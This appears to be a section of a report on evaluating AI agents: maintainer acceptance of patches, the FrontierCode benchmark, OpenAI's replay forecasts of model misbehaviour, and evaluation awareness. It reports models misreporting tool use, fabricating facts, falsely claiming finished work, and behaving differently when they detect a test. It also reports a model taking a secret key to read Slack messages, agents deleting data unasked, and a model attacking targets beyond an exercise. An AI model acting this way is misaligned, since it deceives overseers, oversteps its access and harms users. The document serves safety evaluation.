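The size of the gap is uncertain. The 68% baseline comes from maintainers accepting about 32 of 47 human repairs, so the true rate could plausibly be between 55% and 81%, and METR's error margins don't account for this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognized some of the old human repairs, which would raise the baseline and make the models look worse by comparison. But they ignored the usual requirement to include tests, which helped the models.

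METR also counted patches that failed the benchmark's tests as unacceptable. When maintainers reviewed 31 such patches, covering 27 tasks, they found valid work on only one task. Later audits found overly strict tests in a much larger share of tasks. If they are right, the gap METR reported is somewhat too large.

Agents had one attempt at each task, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't interpret the rejections as evidence of a limit on what the models can do, and expects better prompts would prevent many of them. The newest model in the study came out in September 2025, so the gap may be quite different for current agents.

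### FrontierCode

Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark to grade agents on this standard. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). For every task, the maintainer lists criteria and marks as blockers the ones a solution must meet before they would accept it. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria that it meets.

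Unit tests check what the code does, another program checks that the agent changed no more than it needed to, and a language model judges style. If a correct solution uses different function names than the tests expect, a model adapts the tests. The tests the agent writes must fail on the old code, since a test that passes there can't detect the problem.

One task asks for a new function that handles every warning a program prints. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was correct, so the code would pass an ordinary unit test. The maintainer made this a blocker because a later change to the function would affect only the first line of the warning.

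Each task's author also writes a deliberately wrong solution to see whether the criteria accept it, and an unusual but correct one to see whether they reject it. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode wrongly accepts bad solutions 81% less often than SWE-bench Pro does.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, covers more projects and requires larger changes. It also has more criteria that the instructions don't spell out. If a prompt describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a similar part, for example, the agent should fix both. These are the scores Cognition published with the release, next to those from version 1.1:

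| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gave a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison.

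Blocked solutions get zero and acceptable ones usually lose some points for style, so a score of 49.1% means that at least 49.1% of solutions cleared every blocker. It is not the share of patches that maintainers would accept. The published figures use whichever reasoning setting worked best for each model, which inflates all of them slightly.

#### Rankings on successive versions

The two versions of FrontierCode rank the eight models similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, but SWE-2 drops from third in the older version to sixth in the newer one. Cognition developed both SWE-2 and the benchmark, so it may have tuned the model to the kind of task in the older version. But Kimi K3, the model SWE-2 is built on, lost about as many points, so tuning is a less convincing explanation.

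Terminal-Bench shows a larger change. In Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), SWE-2 has the best score of seven models on version 2.1, with 92.8% against 89.9% for GPT-6 Astra. On the harder version 4, SWE-2 scores 27.3% and GPT-6 Astra 57.9%. The rank correlation between the two versions across the seven models is 0.71, but someone who picked the leader on version 2.1 would have a model that solves less than half as many version 4 tasks as GPT-6 Astra. Six of the seven models scored between 88% and 93% on version 2.1, too close together for their order to mean much.

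#### How close FrontierCode comes to real work

FrontierCode tests more of what maintainers care about than unit tests do, but it still applies criteria that people wrote in advance, whereas in METR's study maintainers looked at each patch. Having maintainers review a sample of FrontierCode solutions without seeing the scores would show how well those scores match maintainers' actual decisions.

FrontierCode's tasks are private, so outsiders can't audit them, and Cognition's own models compete on the leaderboard. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, runs in version 1.1 score zero if the agent looked up material containing the solution, which had inflated scores on SWE-bench Pro. Even a perfect score is evidence only about contributions to established open-source projects, and a company with a different code base and looser standards might get quite different results.

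### Generated suites and production records

METR's study and FrontierCode use tasks that people wrote or selected, so they provide no evidence about generated suites. Keren and colleagues compared generated tasks with a curated benchmark, and Gill and colleagues did the same for reading questions, but neither study used records from agents in service. The closest is the Nubank experiment with simulated customers, in which the simulated and real rankings of four versions of the agent had a correlation of 0.8. With so few versions, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.7 to nearly 1.

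A company would have trouble doing much better, because it rarely has 20 versions of an agent serving customers at once. It could instead compare how a single agent does on different kinds of request. If the agent fails 5% of refunds and 30% of exchanges in a generated suite, the company can check its records for the same pattern. This works only if the records show whether each customer's problem was solved. A closed ticket isn't enough, because tickets can also close when customers give up and stop writing.

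## Forecasting deployed behaviour by replaying past traffic

A company can also use its records to test a new model before release, by replaying old conversations with the new model in place of the old one. The test has good usage coverage from the start because real users supplied the requests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried this at OpenAI in 2026, mostly on ChatGPT conversations. They forecast how often a model will misbehave, for example by inventing a search result, not how often it will complete a task.

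### How a replay works

Suppose a user plans a trip with GPT-5.2 and asks it to add up the costs. To simulate the release of GPT-5.4, the researchers delete everything after that question and have GPT-5.4 answer it. A grader (another language model) then checks the answer for misbehavior, such as "calculator hacking", in which a model does sums with its browser tool while acting as if it had run a web search.

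The full procedure has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent traffic, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehavior.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grading instructions, and use the share of replies that show each behavior as the forecast.
5. After the release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the rates.

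The replay stops after one reply because the user's next message responded to the old model's answer and may not fit the new one. Continuing the conversation would require a simulated user. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. With four releases, they could make three forecasts, each based on the previous model's traffic. The graders looked for 20 behaviours. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and the other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as claiming to have finished unfinished work.

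Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. The researchers registered a first set publicly on March 6, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered a new set on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. After seeing those rates, they corrected two errors in the figures for the baseline methods. The GPT-5.4 results below use the April forecasts and the corrected figures.

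### Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall

OpenAI already compared new models with old ones using difficult prompts from real traffic on which earlier models had misbehaved. These prompts cover nine kinds of disallowed content, so the three forecasts allow 27 comparisons between the two methods. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. The replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those 13, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

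One of the disagreements concerned help with violent crimes. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the share of unsafe answers to the difficult prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, but the replay predicted a fall, and the real rate did fall, from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies.

The replay's lead of 12 correct predictions to 7 is less secure than it looks. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were on extremism, where no model gave an unsafe answer, so the prompts predicted no change. Without extremism, the replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10. Even with extremism included, only one method was right in just five cases. The replay was right in all five, which gives a p-value of about 0.06 on McNemar's test.

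A developer also can't know before a release which rates will change a lot, so the results over all 27 comparisons are a better guide to what to expect. The replay was right in 20 of them and the difficult prompts in 16. In the 14 comparisons with smaller changes, the replay was right eight times and the difficult prompts nine.

### Predicting the rate itself

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, that means a forecast of about 15 or 6.7. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

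| Behavior | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misreport its use of tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2. But calculator hacking tripled, and the replay's forecast for it was 21 times too low. A developer who relied on that forecast would have thought the problem had almost disappeared.

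A much cheaper forecast is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. Williams and colleagues had predicted that the replay would do better than this, and it didn't. They scored each forecast with the negative log-likelihood:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{K}{N}\ln p - \left(1 - \frac{K}{N}\right)\ln(1-p)$$

Here p is the forecast rate, and K of the N real replies showed the behavior. The loss is lowest when p equals the observed rate, and an error by a given factor raises the loss more for a common behavior than for a rare one. The replay had the lower loss on 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average loss was slightly higher (p-value 0.66) because its poor forecasts for fabricated facts and calculator hacking outweighed its good one for lying about tools.

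The paper also reports that the replay came closer than a forecast of no change on 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison favors the replay, because a forecast of no change is sure to do badly on behaviors chosen for having changed. The replay came closer on only 3 of the other 9 behaviors.

Across all 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some of these behaviors are more than 100 times as common as others, so any method that gets the rough order right will have a high correlation. For the published GPT-5.4 figures, the correlation is 0.88 for the replay and 0.87 for the old model's rates. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

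The replay outperformed the difficult prompts, whose results the researchers converted into rates by fitting a line through the results for three earlier models. The replay had a lower loss on six of nine behaviors and a lower average loss (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't treat this as confirmed, because they corrected the fit after seeing the real rates.

### Where the errors came from

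A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real ChatGPT, or because people send the new model different messages. To separate the two, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 a second time after its release, on GPT-5.4's own conversations:

$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{real rate}} = \frac{\text{replay on GPT-5.2 traffic}}{\text{replay on GPT-5.4 traffic}} \times \frac{\text{replay on GPT-5.4 traffic}}{\text{real rate}}$$

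The first fraction on the right shows the effect of using older conversations. The second shows the effect of the environment, since the model and the kind of traffic are the same. The two effects can partly cancel. Suppose the real rate is 30, the replay on new traffic gives 10 and the replay on old traffic gives 15. The environment lowers the estimate by a factor of three, the old conversations raise it by a factor of 1.5, and the forecast is half the real rate.

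Most of the largest errors came from the environment, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect these errors arose mainly because their software for generating replies differed from ChatGPT's, and they have since fixed the difference. The result is encouraging because engineers can improve the simulated environment, whereas they can't control what users ask.

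User traffic still matters because the rate of a typical behavior varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Using only the latest weeks of traffic might therefore improve forecasts. However, OpenAI also changed ChatGPT's instructions during those weeks, which could explain some of the variation.

### Finding new kinds of misbehavior

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1 and is the only new form of misalignment that the researchers know of in ChatGPT traffic from this period. Their automated search found the behavior in a simulated release of GPT-5.1, so OpenAI would have known about it before the actual release if the method had existed then.

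For GPT-5.4, the search of real conversations found no new behaviors. The researchers designed the search to rule out new behaviors more common than about 3 in 100,000. A behavior at that rate would appear about 20 times in their 700,000 conversations. They assume that the search never misses a behavior that occurs at least ten times, but one past success with a fairly common behavior is weak evidence for that assumption.

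### Replaying coding agents

Agent sessions are harder to replay than chats. A coding agent's next step depends on files, test results and network services that may have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model play the tools. They used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with the company's coding agent, Codex. When the new model runs a command, the simulator makes up a plausible reply. It has four aids:

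- the original session, so that it can repeat the real reply to an identical command
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it can run some commands
- a database of replies that tools gave in other sessions
- read-only access to network services

To test the simulator, they showed a judge built on GPT-5.4 the shared beginning of a session and two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. Without the aids, it picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all four aids, this rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% it would reach by guessing.

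This is good evidence that the simulated sessions look real to GPT-5.4, but a better judge might be able to distinguish them from real ones. It is also much weaker evidence than a correct forecast, because a session can look real and still leave out what matters. Suppose an agent's code has a bug, and the simulator reports that all the tests passed. The session looks normal, but the agent never faces the failing test that might have led it to cheat. Serious misbehavior occurs in well under 1% of sessions, so a simulator could be convincing in almost every session and still get the frequency of misbehavior badly wrong.

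The researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own sessions and got rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones. This comparison is more useful than the judge's verdicts because it looks at what the agent did, but it tests only the environment, with a model already in use. The researchers published forecasts for GPT-5.5 as a coding agent, which predicted more misbehaviour in most categories, but they did not publish the real rates for comparison.

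### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than it would in real use. Replay has an advantage here, because the conversations are real. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read complete records of its own runs and say whether each came from ordinary use or a test. They also counted how often GPT-5.2's written reasoning during the runs mentioned how someone might grade or monitor it:

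| Source of the runs | Classified as a test | Reasoned about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 29.1% |
| MonorepoBench (OpenAI's private coding test) | 99.5% | 16.9% |
| AIME (a mathematics contest) | 99.9% | 1.5% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 98.9% | 0.8% |

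The model mostly relied on obvious signs of a test, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called `solution.py`. When it mistook real conversations for tests, the user was often trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

A model that can identify a test when asked may not identify one unprompted or change its behaviour in response. GPT-5.2 classified every SWE-bench run as a test, but it did not write in any of them that someone might be testing its alignment. There is also little reason for it to fix a bug less well in a test. Test recognition therefore probably affects task-completion scores less than measures of rule-breaking or harm, which a model can improve by being more careful whenever it identifies a test.

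Generating more tasks doesn't solve this, because the new tasks can all share the same signs of being a test. The study didn't include suites like TASTE, but their customers are invented, their databases are small, and their requests come in a form that a program can check. Hand-written tasks have many of the same signs, and well-known ones may also be in the model's training data.

Models' awareness of being tested also appears to change their behavior. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes experiments in which models did more covert harm when researchers suppressed this awareness and less when they increased it. Apollo Research (2026), Hobbhahn's organization, warns that a model capable of deception could appear harmless in tests and act differently once deployed.

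Counting how often a model mentions being tested is becoming a less reliable way to measure how often it recognizes tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified 80% of the Institute's evaluations, up from 72% for its predecessor, but mentioned its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

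More recent models often write about being tested in some evaluations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report released with the model in September, reports that Apollo Research found signs of this awareness in 41.1% of its test runs at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Astra rarely misbehaved in these tests, but Apollo concluded that this provides little evidence of how well aligned the model is. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's summary for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra lists still more signs of awareness.

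Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated network where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond the exercise, for example by attacking simulated open-source projects. This fell to 2 of 500 when the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only targets it correctly believes are fake, the test is weaker evidence of how it would treat real ones. But the Institute notes that models from other companies have attacked real systems after wrongly concluding that they were simulated.

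### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts, including in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), which compares simulated releases of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Both models' rates come from the same simulation, so any error that affects them equally cancels out. OpenAI forecast that, compared with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol would produce 40% more disallowed sexual content (0.07% of replies instead of 0.05%), about 40% fewer bad responses on mental health, and about 30% fewer false claims to have finished a task. OpenAI used a 10% significance threshold and did not correct for the number of behaviors, so up to one in ten unchanged behaviors could still appear to have changed.

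OpenAI also replayed GPT-5.5 on its own traffic, which a developer can do before releasing the new model. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior. The simulation showed no calculator hacking by GPT-5.6 Sol. But the least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4 was also of a very low rate of calculator hacking, so the GPT-5.6 Sol result in particular needs checking against real traffic.

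Few of these later forecasts have had such a check so far. OpenAI had also published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but by July it had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare them with the real rates. It promised to prioritise such comparisons in future reports. The safety and alignment sections of the Astra report, two months later, don't show how the July forecasts turned out.

There is one partial check for coding agents. The July simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that users would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI says its monitoring of employees' sessions showed an increase of similar size, but it gives no figures.

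In the Astra report, OpenAI used replay to compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol as coding agents, having both models continue the same 54,218 employee sessions. The grader flagged serious misbehavior in 34 of Astra's continuations and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, a difference too large to be due to chance. In one of the 34, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used the key to read Slack messages.

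Two other findings in the report make the improvement harder to interpret. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. Replayed conversations may therefore not match real ones as closely for newer agents as they did in the GPT-5.2 study. Leaving out the sessions where either model showed awareness made the difference slightly larger, but this can't exclude sessions where a model was aware and didn't write it down. The grader also relies on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to reveal misbehavior there, so some of the fall from 73 to 34 may be due to misbehavior that the grader missed.

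### Limits of replay

A replay can find only what happens in the conversations it samples. Williams and colleagues give the example of a disaster that occurs once in ten million conversations. A replay of a million would have about a one-in-ten chance of containing it. OpenAI puts the practical limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. The researchers suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and correcting the estimated rate afterward, but they haven't yet done this. Finding rare disasters still requires tests that people design to provoke them.

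Old traffic also can't contain requests that people will make only once a model can handle them, such as booking flights when a new release first makes that possible. The ChatGPT sample left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and all traffic from software that connects to the models directly, which is how many companies run their agents. The forecasts therefore don't apply directly to a company's refund agent, even one built on the same model.

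Comparing a forecast with real traffic doesn't reveal the grader's mistakes, because the same grader scores both. If it misses half of all fabricated facts in both the replay and real use, the forecast can look accurate even though both measured rates are half the true rates. To detect this error, people have to check a sample of the grader's decisions.

OpenAI also assessed its own method. It chose the behaviors, the graders and the comparison methods, and it holds the data. The researchers registered their forecasts publicly and disclosed corrections that made their method look worse. But no outsider can repeat the measurements, and the company decides which comparisons to publish.

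#### Public conversations as a substitute

Outsiders can replay public conversations instead. WildChat is a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, which researchers gathered by offering free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to publish the conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. The WildChat forecasts were correct about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

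The graders use a model's full reasoning to detect deception, but outsiders usually can't read it. Without the reasoning, the average error for misaligned behavior rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

An auditor could use such forecasts to find a model's most common problems, but not to confirm a modest improvement. The forecasts may be less accurate for other companies' models, since the WildChat conversations come from ChatGPT users. WildChat contains only chats, so it provides no evidence about whether outsiders could forecast how agents behave. A company that runs its own support agent is better placed to forecast that agent's behavior, because it can replay its customers' conversations before switching to a new model, provided it can also simulate the agent's tools.
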